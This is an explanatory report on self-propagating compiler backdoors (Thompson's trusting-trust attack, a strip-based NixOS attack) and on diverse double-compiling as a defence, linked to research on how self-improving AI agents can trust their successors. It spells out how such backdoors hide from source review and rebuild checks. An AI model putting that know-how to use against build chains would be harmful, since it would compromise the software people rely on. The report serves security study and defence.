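# Trusting-trust attacks and verified compiler bootstrapping as precedents for trusting self-produced successors

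## Self-compiling compilers and the question of trust

A compiler translates source code, the text programmers write, into a binary, the file of instructions a computer executes. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language it compiles. Such a compiler is called self-hosting, and an earlier version's binary compiles each new version. It is an everyday example of a system that produces, or helps produce, its own next version, which this report calls its successor.

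A compiler that compiles itself can pass a fault in its binary on to later versions, even when people build them from clean source. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how to do this on purpose with a backdoor that copies itself. Engineers have since developed several defences. They check one compiler against an independent one, rebuild whole systems from a starting binary small enough to read, and prove theorems about compiler binaries using software that checks every step. Researchers who study self-improving AI systems similarly ask on what grounds a system may trust what it builds, and engineers have fifty years of experience with one version of that question in compilers.

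### Why a compiler needs an earlier copy of itself

Source code matters here because people can read it more easily than a binary. *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (Courant, Lepiller and Scherer, 2022) loosely defines source code as the documents that people design for human understanding, and concedes that the border is blurry. A binary keeps the instructions but drops most of what helps a reader, such as comments and descriptive names. An optimising compiler also rearranges the instructions for speed. Someone could in principle compare a compiler's binary with its source by hand, but Wheeler (2010), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, calls this impractical because compilers are large and complex and change quickly.

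OCaml, Haskell, Scala and Rust all have compilers written in their own languages, so building the OCaml compiler, for example, requires an existing OCaml compiler. As Courant and colleagues explain, developers keep a compiled copy of a slightly older version with the source, use it for the build, and replace it from time to time. The first copy came from elsewhere. According to *What Bootstrapping does*, a page for Rust compiler developers, the original Rust compiler was written in OCaml, but it was abandoned long ago, and today only a slightly older Rust compiler can build a new one.

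Some projects specify which earlier versions of a compiler can build a new one. Go's compiler has been written in Go since version 1.5, and its build notes require version 1.24.6 or later to build version 1.26. A comment in the source code of Go (2022) sets 1.26.0 as the minimum for building 1.28. Each build also compiles the new source twice, first with the old compiler and then with the compiler produced by the first pass. After a single pass, the new compiler would contain the new logic, but in machine code generated by the old compiler.

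Programmers call all this bootstrapping, but the word is confusing because it has two meanings. Compiler developers use it for building a compiler with an earlier binary of itself, while people who assemble operating systems use it for building a whole set of tools from an initial stock of ready-made binaries, called the bootstrap seed.

### Three generations of one compiler

Wheeler writes c(s, e) for the output of compiler binary e on source s. This is shorthand for a longer expression that also lists the environment and other inputs, such as libraries, and it is enough when those stay fixed. If s is the source of a compiler, then c(s, e) is also a compiler binary and can replace e in the next build.

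A small example from Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, shows what can happen along such a chain. In the C language, `\n` inside a piece of text stands for the newline character. Suppose a programmer wants to add `\v` for the vertical tab, which is character number 11 in the standard ASCII table. The natural source code for this amounts to "on reading `\v`, return the character `\v`". The existing binary, e₀, rejects that source with an error message, because `\v` is not yet legal C. So the programmer first writes a source s₁ that contains the number 11 outright, builds a binary from it, and only then switches to the natural version, s₂:

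```
e₁ = c(s₁, e₀)
e₂ = c(s₂, e₁)
e₃ = c(s₂, e₂)
```

The number 11 appears in the source s₁ but not in s₂. The binaries e₂ and e₃ still turn `\v` into 11, because e₁ inserted the number when it compiled s₂ into e₂, and e₂ inserted it again when it compiled s₂ into e₃. Each new binary now gets the number from the previous one, even though the current source doesn't contain it.

Suppose the programmer mistypes s₁, writing 12, the form feed, where it should have 11. The binary e₁ then turns `\v` into 12. The next source, s₂, contains no mistake, but e₂, e₃ and every later binary still turn `\v` into 12, so rebuilding does not fix the error. A popular check, the compiler bootstrap test, does not catch it either. In this test, developers build the compiler, rebuild it with the result, rebuild it once more and see whether the last two binaries are the same. Here they will be the same, provided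 the compiler is deterministic, because every binary in the chain makes the same mistake. Wheeler notes more generally that a compiler can pass this test and still be incorrect or malicious.

The slip is invented. Courant and colleagues describe such bugs as rare, but they heard of two real ones that passed from one compiler binary to the next in this way. One was in a minimal compiler for the language Scheme, and the other was in an early version of Caml, OCaml's ancestor.

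### Three questions about a compiler

The example shows that asking whether a compiler is trustworthy combines at least three questions, which can have different answers.

One question is whether the source describes the program people want, without errors or hidden extras. Wheeler recounts that around 1994 a developer at the software company Borland added an undocumented account with a fixed password to the InterBase database server. He reports that the company released the source in July 2000 and that outside developers found the account within six months. Compilation had worked correctly, and because the backdoor was in the source, people could find it by reading.

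Another is whether the binary does what its source code specifies and nothing else, a property called source-binary correspondence. Wheeler defines a binary as corresponding to a source if and only if it always behaves as the source specifies, provided the environment it runs in behaves correctly. The slip above is a failure of correspondence because s₂ is right but e₂ does not do what s₂ specifies. Correspondence alone does not make a program safe either, since a binary can correspond to a malicious source.

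Reproducible-builds projects have many people compile the same source and compare their results to check whether a binary corresponds to its source. This catches a distributor who swaps in a different binary after compilation. But Courant and colleagues point out that the people who rebuild mostly do so in an identical environment, which they get from the provider they are trying to check. If the compiler in that environment is corrupt, they all reproduce the same corrupt result.

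The remaining question is whether later generations will stay correct. Suppose e corresponds to its source s, and s describes a correct compiler, meaning one whose outputs always correspond to its inputs. Then c(s′, e) corresponds to s′ for any source s′, including the source of the compiler's next version. If s′ also describes a correct compiler, the same reasoning applies to the version after that. The guarantee can therefore extend to later versions, but only if the first binary is sound and the source is checked again at every step. A single lapse may do lasting damage, as in the example, where the source was wrong for only one generation but the binaries stayed wrong.

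### What a guarantee rests on

Any argument that a binary corresponds to its source will rely on something that the argument does not itself establish. The trusted base of a guarantee is everything of this kind: whatever must be right for the guarantee to hold and that the guarantee does not show to be right. "Trusted" records a dependence here. It is not a compliment. (Wheeler uses the word differently, for things in which one has justified confidence.)

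CompCert, a C compiler, is a good illustration because it comes with a mathematical proof of correctness. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), an account of that proof, lists what one must still trust: the formal definitions of the source and target languages, the tools that turn the compiler's description into a binary, and Coq, the program that checked the proof. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined these dependencies in detail in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. They had reason to, since CompCert users had encountered bugs, some of which could produce incorrect code without warning.

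One item on the list, the OCaml compiler, is self-hosting. Most of CompCert is written in Coq's own language. A tool called the extractor converts that text into OCaml, and the OCaml compiler then produces the binary. The proof is about the Coq text, but the program that users run also depends on the OCaml compiler and the long line of earlier compilers used to build it.

### Testing a program and proving a theorem about it

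Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and checking the results. This works well for mistakes that show up often but badly for rare ones, because testers cannot try every input. A function of two 64-bit numbers already has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs, and a compiler's input can be arbitrarily long. Wheeler adds that a deliberate backdoor will typically respond only to very specific inputs, which a tester is extremely unlikely to try.

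A proof can cover all inputs at once. For example, a toy compiler for sums might translate a number n into the instruction "push n", which puts n on top of a stack. It translates a + b into the code for a, then the code for b, then "add", which replaces the top two entries with their sum. The theorem is that running the compiled code for any expression puts its value on top of the stack and leaves the rest unchanged. For a single number, this is immediate. For a + b, we can assume the theorem holds for the smaller expressions a and b, so their code puts the two values on the stack, and "add" replaces them with their sum. Since every expression is either a number or a sum of smaller expressions, these two cases cover infinitely many programs.

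The theorem, however, is about a mathematical model. If the model's numbers can grow without limit but the machine's numbers stop at 64 bits, a compiled program can print a wrong sum even though the theorem is true. Paulson (2017), in *Computational Logic*, makes this point about formal verification in general, the practice of proving that a design satisfies a precise specification. Every model leaves out some details of the real system, and he considers it a misconception that proof removes the need for testing.

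Proofs about real compilers are far too long to check reliably by eye, so people write them using a theorem prover, a program that helps construct the proof and checks its steps. But a theorem prover is also a large program with bugs, which raises the question of why we should trust its checks.

The usual answer goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a system that the computer scientist Robin Milner designed. Its central idea was that only a small part of the program, the kernel, could create theorems. A theorem is data of a special type that only the kernel's functions can make, and each of these functions implements one rule of logic. Paulson's example is a function called CONJ, which takes a theorem φ and a theorem ψ and returns the theorem "φ and ψ". Users may write any code they like to automate the search for proofs, but that code can obtain a theorem only by calling the kernel. If the code is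 faulty, the search may fail or prove something other than what the user had in mind, but it cannot turn a falsehood into a theorem.

HOL4 and HOL Light, two provers important to verified compilers, descend from this design. They are named after higher-order logic (HOL), the logic they use. Coq achieves a similar result differently. As Monniaux and Boulmé explain, the user's automation builds a complete proof as a data object, which the kernel then checks.

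All of this shrinks the trusted base but does not eliminate it. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate that Coq has averaged one critical bug a year. One of these, in a component that speeds up calculation, let users prove "false", from which every other statement follows. Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally exploit such a bug in a way that also escaped inspection and testing. That seems reasonable, though it assumes that nobody is trying to exploit one. Using the prover to verify itself does not remove the dependence on the prover either. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) explains that a bug in the prover might allow a false proof that the prover has no bugs.

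### The question about successors

A compiler produces its successor in a limited sense, since people write the new source and the old binary only translates it. But that translation determines the machine code of the new version, which may do things the old one could not, as with `\v`. This raises a question of trust that researchers on self-improving agents ask in much more general terms.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call the general problem robust delegation. An agent builds a successor more capable than itself and wants the successor to serve its goals. The agent fully controls the design but cannot check the successor's decisions one by one, because a successor whose every move it could predict would not be worth building. Demski and Garrabrant use the term Vingean reflection for the trust this requires, which is confidence that a future self will apply its intelligence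 to one's goals, without an exact prediction of what it will do. A compiler correctness theorem provides a somewhat similar assurance. It specifies how the compiler's emitted instructions must behave, even for a program nobody has written yet, without listing those instructions.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) contrasts approving one particular action of a second agent with affirming in advance that any judgement the second agent might make is correct. An agent that replaces itself needs the broader assurance, which is hard to obtain because Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability.

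In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) pose the question for present-day AI agents that rewrite their own code or prompts. In their model, a gate must accept or reject every proposed update. The gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. They prove that no gate can be both for every possible update. The proof constructs an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is a mistake. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result on what programs can decide about other programs. The result still allows gates that are sound but incomplete. A gate that rejects everything is sound but useless, while others could accept some updates for good reasons and reject the rest.

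To find such reasons for a compiler, we have to ask what anyone would need to know about e and s′ before replacing e with c(s′, e). The corresponding question for an agent is what it would need to know about its own reasoning and its successor's before handing over control.

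## How a compiler can hide a backdoor that copies itself

The wrong `\v` accidentally outlasted the typing mistake that caused it. A programmer can deliberately use the same effect to preserve something much more harmful than a form feed. Ten years before Thompson published his lecture, two evaluators working for the US Air Force described how to do this.

In 1974, Paul Karger and Roger Schell studied the security of Multics, an operating system they considered the most secure then available. As they recall in *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002), they hid backdoors, which they called trap doors, by patching Multics binaries directly. A customer could remove such a patch by recompiling the system from source, and the Pentagon's contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to supply the source for this purpose. But Karger and Schell saw that a trap door in the compiler for PL/I,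 the language Multics was written in, could get around this precaution by adding trap doors to the operating system whenever someone compiled it. The compiler trap door could also survive a rebuild of the compiler by detecting when the compiler was compiling itself.

They described the compiler trap door only as a possibility. They did plant a simpler one, which they made harmless, in the Multics development system at MIT, and Honeywell distributed it to the Pentagon with the rest of the software. Nobody found it until about a year after the study came out, although the study contained a hint.

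Thompson took the idea from Karger and Schell's study. He credited it in print to an "Unknown Air Force Document" and asked readers for a better reference. Karger and Schell gave him a copy, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

### A program that carries its own text

A backdoor that copies itself into each new compiler has to carry its own text, which seems to lead to a regress. If a program contains its own text, then that text must include the copy, which must include a further copy, and so on. The first stage of Thompson's lecture shows the way out, with a program that prints its own source. Programmers now call such a program a quine. In outline, it looks like this:

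```
s = [ the character codes of B ]
B
```

B is everything in the program after the first line, and the first line defines s, a list of the character codes of B. When the program runs, B prints s as numbers, which reproduces the first line, and then prints s as characters, which reproduces B. The list does not have to include its own text, which would cause an infinite regress, because the program can generate that text from the entries.

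(Thompson admits that his own example is not quite self-reproducing. It writes some entries as characters and prints them as numbers, so the first output differs slightly from the original. That output then reproduces itself exactly.)

Thompson points out that another program can easily write a program of this kind, and that B can include any amount of extra text, which the program will print along with everything else. The extra text in his example is a harmless comment, but it could also be a backdoor.

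### Two triggers and a clean source

The second stage of the lecture is the `\v` example, and the third combines it with self-reproduction.

Thompson begins with a compiler that looks in the source it is compiling for a pattern from `login`, the Unix program that asks users for their passwords. When it finds the pattern, the compiler produces a `login` that accepts either the user's real password or one fixed password that Thompson knows, so he can log in as any user. The backdoor would not stay secret for long, because anyone who glanced at the compiler's source would see the extra code.

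He therefore adds a second trigger, which matches the source of the compiler itself. Its replacement code is a self-reproducing program that inserts both triggers. The rest follows the procedure for `\v`:

1. Write both triggers into the compiler's source, and build it with the honest compiler.
2. Install the resulting binary as the official compiler.
3. Delete both triggers from the source.

The source is now clean. When someone rebuilds the compiler with the installed binary, the second trigger fires and inserts both triggers into the new binary. When someone rebuilds `login`, the first trigger fires and the new `login` accepts the fixed password. An auditor could read the source of both programs line by line and find nothing wrong.

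Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not create entirely yourself, and that no amount of checking source code will protect you from untrusted code. His example supports the second claim much better than the first. It shows that reading the source is not enough, but it leaves open whether some other check on someone else's binary would be enough.

### The code from 1975

Thompson's lecture only outlined the triggers. At a conference in March 2023, he said he had been waiting ever since for someone to ask him for the code, and nobody had. Russ Cox, a developer of the Go language, then asked for it and published it with an explanation in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023). The program consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. The file dates show that Thompson had finished it by June 1975, and it can't be much older because it doesn't work in the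 Unix release of June 1974.

The program works by text substitution. Each time the compiler reads a line of source, before any translation, the program compares the line with a few exact strings. One is the line in `login` that encrypts the password a user has typed. After that line, the program adds a few statements that also accept the password "codenih". The other strings come from the compiler's own source. One of them could also appear in unrelated code, so the program looks for it only after it has found a more distinctive line. It then inserts calls to itself, and at the end of the file it adds its whole text by the quine technique. If a programmer asks the compiler to display the text at this stage, where the additions would be visible, the program does nothing.

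Cox was surprised at how small and straightforward the original backdoor was, because he had always imagined something more complex, with pattern matching deep inside the compiler. He also wrote a modern equivalent for the Go compiler, and that backdoor remained after he restored the clean source and rebuilt the compiler.

Cox ran the 1975 code in an emulator of the Unix system Thompson had written it for. The uninfected compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the infected one 12,918 bytes. When Cox used each to compile the same clean compiler source, each produced a binary the same size as itself. He then installed the infected compiler, rebuilt the compiler and `login` from clean source, and logged in as the system's administrator with the password "codenih".

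### Why rebuilding cannot expose it

The two file sizes in Cox's experiment illustrate something we can prove in Wheeler's notation, where c(s, e) is what e makes from s. Suppose the compiler is deterministic, and write h(x) for the binary that an honest copy of it makes from the source text x. Let s be the clean source of the compiler, and let s⁺ be the same text with the two triggers added. Now consider two binaries:

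```
A = h(s)      (honest)
T = h(s⁺)     (infected)
```

The honest binary A does what s specifies, so c(x, A) = h(x) for every source x. The infected binary T gives the same results as A except in two cases. When the input is `login`, it adds the backdoor. When the input is s, it inserts the triggers and so compiles s⁺ instead. It follows that

```
c(s, A) = h(s)  = A
c(s, T) = h(s⁺) = T
```

When either binary, A or T, compiles the clean source s, it produces an exact copy of itself. Both are therefore fixed points of the operation "compile s", and rebuilding any number of times leaves each one unchanged.

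Suppose a check examines only the source and whether successive rebuilds agree. With either binary, A or T, the source is s and the rebuilds agree, so the check must give both the same verdict. The compiler bootstrap test is a check of this kind, which is why an infected compiler can pass it.

By the same equations, the attacker needs only one build, c(s⁺, A) = T, to get from the honest fixed point to the infected one. After that, nobody needs s⁺ again. In practice, the infected binary may need an extra rebuild before it reproduces itself exactly. When Cox first rebuilt the infected compiler from clean source, the result differed from its parent in six bytes, because the compiler had recorded the name of its source file and the malicious source file had a different name. The next rebuild was identical to the one before it.

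An expert could still detect T by examining it instruction by instruction. Anyone who has both compilers can also tell them apart, because T is a different file from A and produces a different `login`. But the owner of T usually has no copy of A, so diverse double-compiling uses an independent compiler to make one for comparison.

### How people noticed the original

Thompson's backdoor spread from his own machines to those of PWB, another Unix group at Bell Labs. According to Cox, every account agrees that it went no further. The accounts differ on how it was discovered.

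The best-known version had a bug that made the compiler grow when it was recompiled. In *Thompson trojan put into practice*, a discussion on a Unix history mailing list, Thompson (2021) recalls that the PWB group recompiled the compiler twice and it grew by one byte each time. They experimented until they had broken the self-reproducing part, though he is not sure they ever realised what was going on. He says the bug was his. Because of it, this version of T was not a fixed point, so comparing successive rebuilds would normally have exposed it.

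Cox accepts the story but says the file must have grown by two bytes at every second rebuild, because Unix then rounded binaries up to an even number of bytes. The code Cox published does not have the bug, and Thompson told him he had not kept the version that did, so nobody can now reproduce the growth from the original.

The oldest accounts do not mention growth. Dennis Ritchie, who created Unix with Thompson, described the backdoor in a November 1982 message to an online discussion group, sent from an address ending in his initials (dmr, 1982, *Joy of reproduction*). Plotnick (1983), *Need trojan horse info*, reposts that message with a reply from John Mashey, who had used one of the infected PWB systems. Ritchie wrote that the backdoor lasted several months, until someone copied the relevant binary from another system. Copying that binary would have ended the infection whether or not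 anyone had detected it, since it amounts to replacing T with A.

Mashey recalled that the backdoor was detected because the infected compiler's list of function names included one that appeared nowhere in the source. He thought it would never have been found if Thompson had not lazily put the extra code in a separate function. Even then, he doubted that anyone would have known what had happened if Thompson had not left everything lying around on the research group's machine.

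Linderman's (2021) recollection, from the same discussion as Thompson's, may reconcile the two stories. He remembers that a colleague, Larry Wehr, listed the names in the compiler, possibly because of the extra byte, and found a subroutine that was missing from the source. McIlroy (2021) recalls in that discussion that someone at PWB noticed an experimental version of the compiler on the research machine and took it. Thompson said in 2023 that he had got somebody to steal it from him. Both accounts can be true if Thompson left it there as bait.

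All of these accounts come from memory, and even the 1982 messages were written about seven years after the event. The evidence for the stray name is stronger, because Mashey reported it early and Linderman remembers it too. The evidence for the growth is mainly Thompson's word, although he was in a good position to know about his own bug. It is unclear whether the PWB group ever understood what they had found. Both clues came from mistakes that Thompson could have avoided, so the episode is weak evidence about the chances of catching a more careful attacker.

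### What happens when the source changes

The proof about T concerns only one source, s, but developers keep changing their compilers. If they replace s with a new version, s′, and someone compiles it with T, there are three possibilities.

If the lines that the trigger matches are still there, and the inserted text still works with the code around them, the new compiler is infected too. If someone has rewritten one of those lines, the trigger does not fire. Then c(s′, T) = h(s′), which is an honest binary, and the infection ends without anyone learning that it existed. The trigger can also fire when the surrounding code has changed. The inserted text may then refer to a variable that no longer exists, and the build will probably stop with an error about a name that is not in the source. Thompson's code can fail in either of these ways, because it compares exact lines and its insertion into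 `login` uses variables from the surrounding code.

An attacker could write looser patterns but would still have to guess how other people will rewrite a program over many years. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note this difficulty with Thompson's attack in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*. They add that it is unclear how long such a backdoor would persist in practice, because few documented implementations exist. Their own attack avoids the problem because it never reads source code.

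### A backdoor carried by a tool that edits binaries

Thompson said in his lecture that he could have chosen any program that handles programs, such as an assembler or a loader. Malka and colleagues chose `strip`, a small utility that removes unneeded information, such as function names, from finished binaries. It doesn't read or write source code. They tested the attack on NixOS, a version of Linux whose packages all go through the same sequence of build steps. By default, one of the last steps runs `strip` on the files the compiler has just made.

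Their attacker can replace one program in the NixOS bootstrap seed. The attacker cannot alter any source code or any of the recipes that describe how to build a package. For a tool to carry a self-propagating backdoor under these limits, it has to satisfy three conditions:

- The build must trust a ready-made copy of the tool before it builds the tool from source. NixOS has `strip` in its seed, along with a compiler and other basic programs.
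- An earlier copy of the tool must modify a newly built copy. This happens when NixOS builds a new `strip` and then runs the old one on it.
- The modified copy must later do the same job. Each later stage of the build uses the new `strip` on the programs it produces, including the next `strip`.

A self-hosting compiler also meets these conditions, if we count producing a new copy as a way of modifying it. But Thompson's T must find particular lines in the compiler's source, whereas an infected `strip` only has to detect that it is running as `strip` and then add its payload to the files it processes. If developers completely rewrote the source of `strip`, the old infected copy would still infect the new one when processing it. The `strip` attack depends on the format of binaries and the order of the build steps, but developers change these much less often than they change source code.

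Using `strip` also widens the attack's reach, because `strip` processes binaries from many compilers, whereas a corrupted C compiler affects programs written in the languages it compiles. The infected programs in the test included some written in C, Rust and Go.

To measure this reach, Malka and colleagues put an infected `strip` in the seed and built the complete graphical installer of NixOS. Every package built successfully. The payload was harmless and made each infected program print a line of text on starting. The installer contained 3,799 programs that a user can start, of which 3,791 can run from the command line. All but one of these 3,791 printed the line. The exception was the web browser Firefox, whose recipe turns `strip` off.

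They also ran the NixOS functional tests for the graphical installer, which start a whole virtual machine and carry out tasks such as installing the system. None failed, which is good evidence that the infection did not break the programs the tests covered. It is weaker evidence that a harmful payload would go unnoticed, because this payload only printed its marker, and it printed nothing during package builds to avoid breaking the tests that run there.

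The evidence has other limits. Malka and colleagues followed the backdoor through a single run of the NixOS build, where it passed through a few successive copies of `strip`, but not through years of releases. Their prototype handles one processor architecture and leaves out shared libraries, the files of common code that many programs use. Other versions of Linux build their tools differently and may not run `strip` by default, so the attack might not work on them without changes. The researchers deliberately made the prototype easy to detect, and it infected everything it could. They suggest that a real attacker could have the backdoor copy itself only into later versions of `strip` and wait, perhaps for years, until it reached its target.

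Tools other than `strip` could also carry such a backdoor. Malka and colleagues checked close to forty utilities that the NixOS build uses by name. One other, `patchelf`, which changes the paths where programs look for their libraries, clearly met all three conditions. The copying commands `cp` and `install` were plausible carriers, depending on how each package installs its files. Most of the rest do not normally touch finished programs. For example, `sed` edits source text and `tar` handles archives.

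Anyone deciding whether to trust a build has to consider more programs than the compiler. Rebuilding with the same seed reproduces the infection exactly, and Malka and colleagues argue that even a comparison with a second compiler will miss it if both builds use the same `strip`.

### Real attacks on build tools

In a trusting-trust attack, a backdoor sits in the binary of a build tool and copies itself into later versions of that tool when people build them from clean source. Most attacks on build systems are simpler, though people often mention Thompson's lecture when one makes the news. Four well-known incidents show how much the self-copying requirement rules out.

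SUNSPOT, the implant behind the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, resembles the first part of the attack. As Malka and colleagues summarise it, the implant waited for the compiler to start and then altered a source file during the build, so the shipped program differed from the source in the company's repository. But SUNSPOT altered the compiler's input and did not copy itself into the next compiler. Building the same repository source on a machine without the implant would have produced a clean program.

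The attack on xz, a widely used compression tool, was discovered in 2024. The attacker hid the payload among files that accompany the build and used the steps for building a release to activate it. As with Thompson's backdoor, reviewers who read only the ordinary source would have missed it. But the malicious material was in the files that the project distributed, and a build without those files would not have contained the backdoor.

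In the 2015 XcodeGhost attack, developers downloaded altered copies of Xcode, Apple's software for building apps. By the usual account, these copies added malicious code to the apps built with them, even when the developers' own source code was clean. The apps did not infect other copies of Xcode, so the attack reached new developers only when they downloaded an altered copy.

Induc, a 2009 virus that targeted the Delphi programming system, comes closest to this kind of backdoor. jpluimers (2016) counts it as a real compiler virus in *Ken Thompson*, a blog post about the lecture. Induc is usually described as altering a library that Delphi included in every program it compiled. Programs built from clean source therefore carried the virus, and if another Delphi developer ran one, it altered the library on that machine too. Induc did copy itself through compilation, but it changed a library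 rather than the compiler's own binary, and it reached new machines when people ran infected programs, without anyone rebuilding Delphi.

On these descriptions, Induc reproduced itself when ordinary programs were built, and the other three did not reproduce through building at all. Thompson's backdoor at PWB passed from one version of the compiler to the next even though the source was clean. None of the four did this, and neither did Shai-Hulud, a more recent worm that spread among packages in the JavaScript registry npm. Malka and colleagues explain that it used stolen credentials to publish infected versions of other packages. The malicious code was visible in the source of each infected version, and rebuilding from the original source removed it.

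Cox says attackers have not needed Thompson's method because there are far easier ways to attack the software supply chain. Many people run binaries that nobody has compared with their source, or download and run source code that nobody has read. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because a backdoor of this kind leaves no trace in the source and a competent attacker would not repeat Thompson's mistakes.

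## Checking a compiler against an independent second compiler

In 1998 Henry Spencer outlined, in a brief online post, how the owner of an infected compiler T could make the missing honest copy, A. The owner would compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, compile the source again with the result, and compare the second result with the suspect binary. Others repeated the suggestion over the next few years, and in 2004 someone wrote on the mailing list of GCC, a widely used compiler, "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it," but there was no public evidence that anyone had tried it.

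Wheeler published the first demonstration of the technique in 2005 and named it diverse double-compiling (DDC). His dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, states DDC's assumptions, proves what follows from them and applies the technique to GCC.

### Two compilations and a comparison

DDC has four inputs. The binary under test is cA, and sA is the source it supposedly came from. The compiler that supposedly built cA is its parent, and sP is the parent's source. Finally, cT is a second compiler that is able to compile sP. (The T stands for "trusted", Wheeler's word for this compiler. It has nothing to do with the infected binary T.) The tester then runs two compilations:

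```
stage1 = c(sP, cT)
stage2 = c(sA, stage1)
```

If stage2 and cA are identical, bit for bit, then cA corresponds to sA, provided certain assumptions hold.

In the simplest case, sP and sA are identical, as in Go's two-pass build. In other cases, the parent is an older version or the same version built with different settings.

Wheeler strongly recommends that the tester first rebuild cA by exactly the process that supposedly created it. An infected compiler passes this check, because c(s, T) = T, but the check is still useful as a control. If the official process does not reproduce cA, the tester is missing some input, and DDC would fail for the same reason whether or not there is a backdoor.

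### Why stage1 can differ from cA when stage2 must match it

DDC does not require stage1 to resemble cA, so it can work even though two compilers almost never produce the same binary from the same source. Stage1 and cA can differ in every byte, and cT may even generate code for a different kind of processor. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* lists the belief that such differences make the comparison fail among the most persistent misconceptions about DDC.

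If two sound C compilers each compile a program that prints the result of 2 + 2, the two binaries will almost certainly differ, but both will print 4, because a program's output depends on its source. The same reasoning applies to a compiler, which is a program whose output is another binary. The compiler cT made stage1 from sP, and some other compiler made the parent binary, cP, from the same source. Stage1 and cP are different files, but both do what sP specifies. When each compiles sA, stage1 produces stage2 and cP produces cA, so stage2 and cA should be identical.

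This is also why one compilation would not be enough. cA and c(sA, cT) are the output of two different compilers, so a mismatch between them would prove nothing.

The clean and infected compilers from the last section make a good test. Let s be the clean source, with sP = sA = s, and let s⁺ be the same source with the triggers added. As before, h(x) is the binary that an honest copy of the compiler makes from x. The honest binary is A = h(s), and the infected one is T = h(s⁺).

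| | Clean case: cA = A | Infected case: cA = T |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild with itself, c(s, cA) | A, so it matches | T, so it matches |
| stage1 = c(s, cT) | works like A, with different bytes | the same file as in the clean case |
| stage2 = c(s, stage1) | h(s) = A | h(s) = A |
| Compare stage2 with cA | identical | different |

The tester makes stage2 without running cA, so the triggers in T cannot activate. In both cases, the tester ends up with a copy of A despite starting without one.

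The same reasoning covers the mistyped `\v`, where every later binary produced 12 although the source s₂ was correct. If the C compiler cT handles `\v` properly, stage1 and stage2 both turn it into 11. The faulty binary turns it into 12, so it differs from stage2.

### What the three proofs assume

Wheeler stated his argument as three theorems in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics. The program Prover9 found the proofs, and a separate checker, Ivy, verified each step. Wheeler used another tool, Mace4, to confirm that the assumptions of each theorem do not contradict one another, since anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions.

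The main theorem concludes that if stage2 equals cA, then cA corresponds exactly to sA. Apart from definitions, it has two assumptions:

- cT translates sP accurately.
- sP describes a compiler that, once somebody has compiled it accurately, will translate sA accurately.

Since cT translates sP accurately, stage1 translates sA accurately. So its output, stage2, corresponds to sA. If cA is the same file as stage2, then cA also corresponds to sA.

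The theorem holds wherever cA came from, even if the tester downloaded it from a stranger. The proof that stage2 corresponds to sA also doesn't depend on comparing stage2 with cA, so a tester who accepts the two assumptions has a usable compiler even if the comparison fails.

But if honest compilers rarely passed the test, the main theorem would be of little use. Wheeler therefore proved separately that stage2 and cA are always equal under benign conditions:

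- cT translates sP accurately.
- The parent binary, cP, corresponds to sP.
- cP really did produce cA from sA.
- The compiler that sP describes is deterministic and portable when it compiles sA, so it gives the same output every time and on every machine involved.

This theorem doesn't require the parent to be a good compiler. If sP contains a mistake that affects the compilation of sA, the mistake will have the same effect on cA and stage2, so they will still match. If they don't match, at least one of the four conditions is false, but the mismatch doesn't show which one, and the false condition need not involve an attack. For example, somebody could add unused bytes to the end of an honest cA. The file would still correspond to sA, but it would no longer equal stage2.

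The remaining theorem derives the condition about cP from the compiler's history. If a "grandparent" compiler produced cP from sP and translated it accurately, then cP corresponds to sP. Wheeler kept this theorem separate because a compiler may have no grandparent, for example if someone translated sP into machine code by hand.

These proofs range from 10 to 30 lines in Prover9's format. There is little room for doubt about the logic, and almost all the uncertainty is about whether the assumptions are true of a particular compiler at a particular time.

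### What the second compiler has to get right

The assumption about cT concerns only how it compiles sP. The compiler may mistranslate other programs, and may even contain backdoors that target them, as long as none of this affects how it compiles sP. It can also be slow and support only the language features that sP uses. It is much easier to believe that a compiler meets this assumption than that it has no faults.

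Suppose, however, that cT has a backdoor aimed at s. The infection in T stays hidden only if the tester's stage2 equals T, which is h(s⁺). That requires stage1 to compile s as if it were s⁺, so cT must have put the triggers of s⁺ into stage1. A different backdoor in cT would normally produce a stage2 that matches neither A nor T, and the comparison would fail. An attacker therefore needs to corrupt both compilers in ways that have exactly the same effect here.

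Wheeler argues that diverse double-compiling (DDC) gives the defender an unusual advantage. In most security problems, the defender has to protect many components, and the attacker needs only one weak point. With DDC, the defender chooses the second compiler, cT, possibly years after the attack, and can repeat the test with several compilers. The defender could even write a compiler and keep it secret. To escape detection, the attacker must already have corrupted every compiler the defender uses.

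The advantage depends on the two compilers being independent, and Wheeler suggests several ways to achieve this. They should share little or no code, and ideally neither cA nor its parent has ever compiled any version of cT. An old compiler is a good choice if there is an authentic copy, since to subvert it an attacker would have had to plan for a program that did not yet exist. Running the test on a different operating system or processor protects against tampering with the original machine. The tester can also change the text of sP without changing its meaning, for instance by renaming variables. Thompson's triggers compared exact lines, so they could easily miss the rewritten source.

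A well-known objection to relying on independent programs is that they can share errors. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different developers write programs to one specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Two compilers might share a mistake too, and Wheeler accepts that DDC would miss an error that affected both sides in the same way. But he replies that two teams are extremely unlikely to write the same self-copying backdoor by accident, and that DDC depends on only one pair of inputs, sP and sA, whereas Knight and Leveson tried a million.

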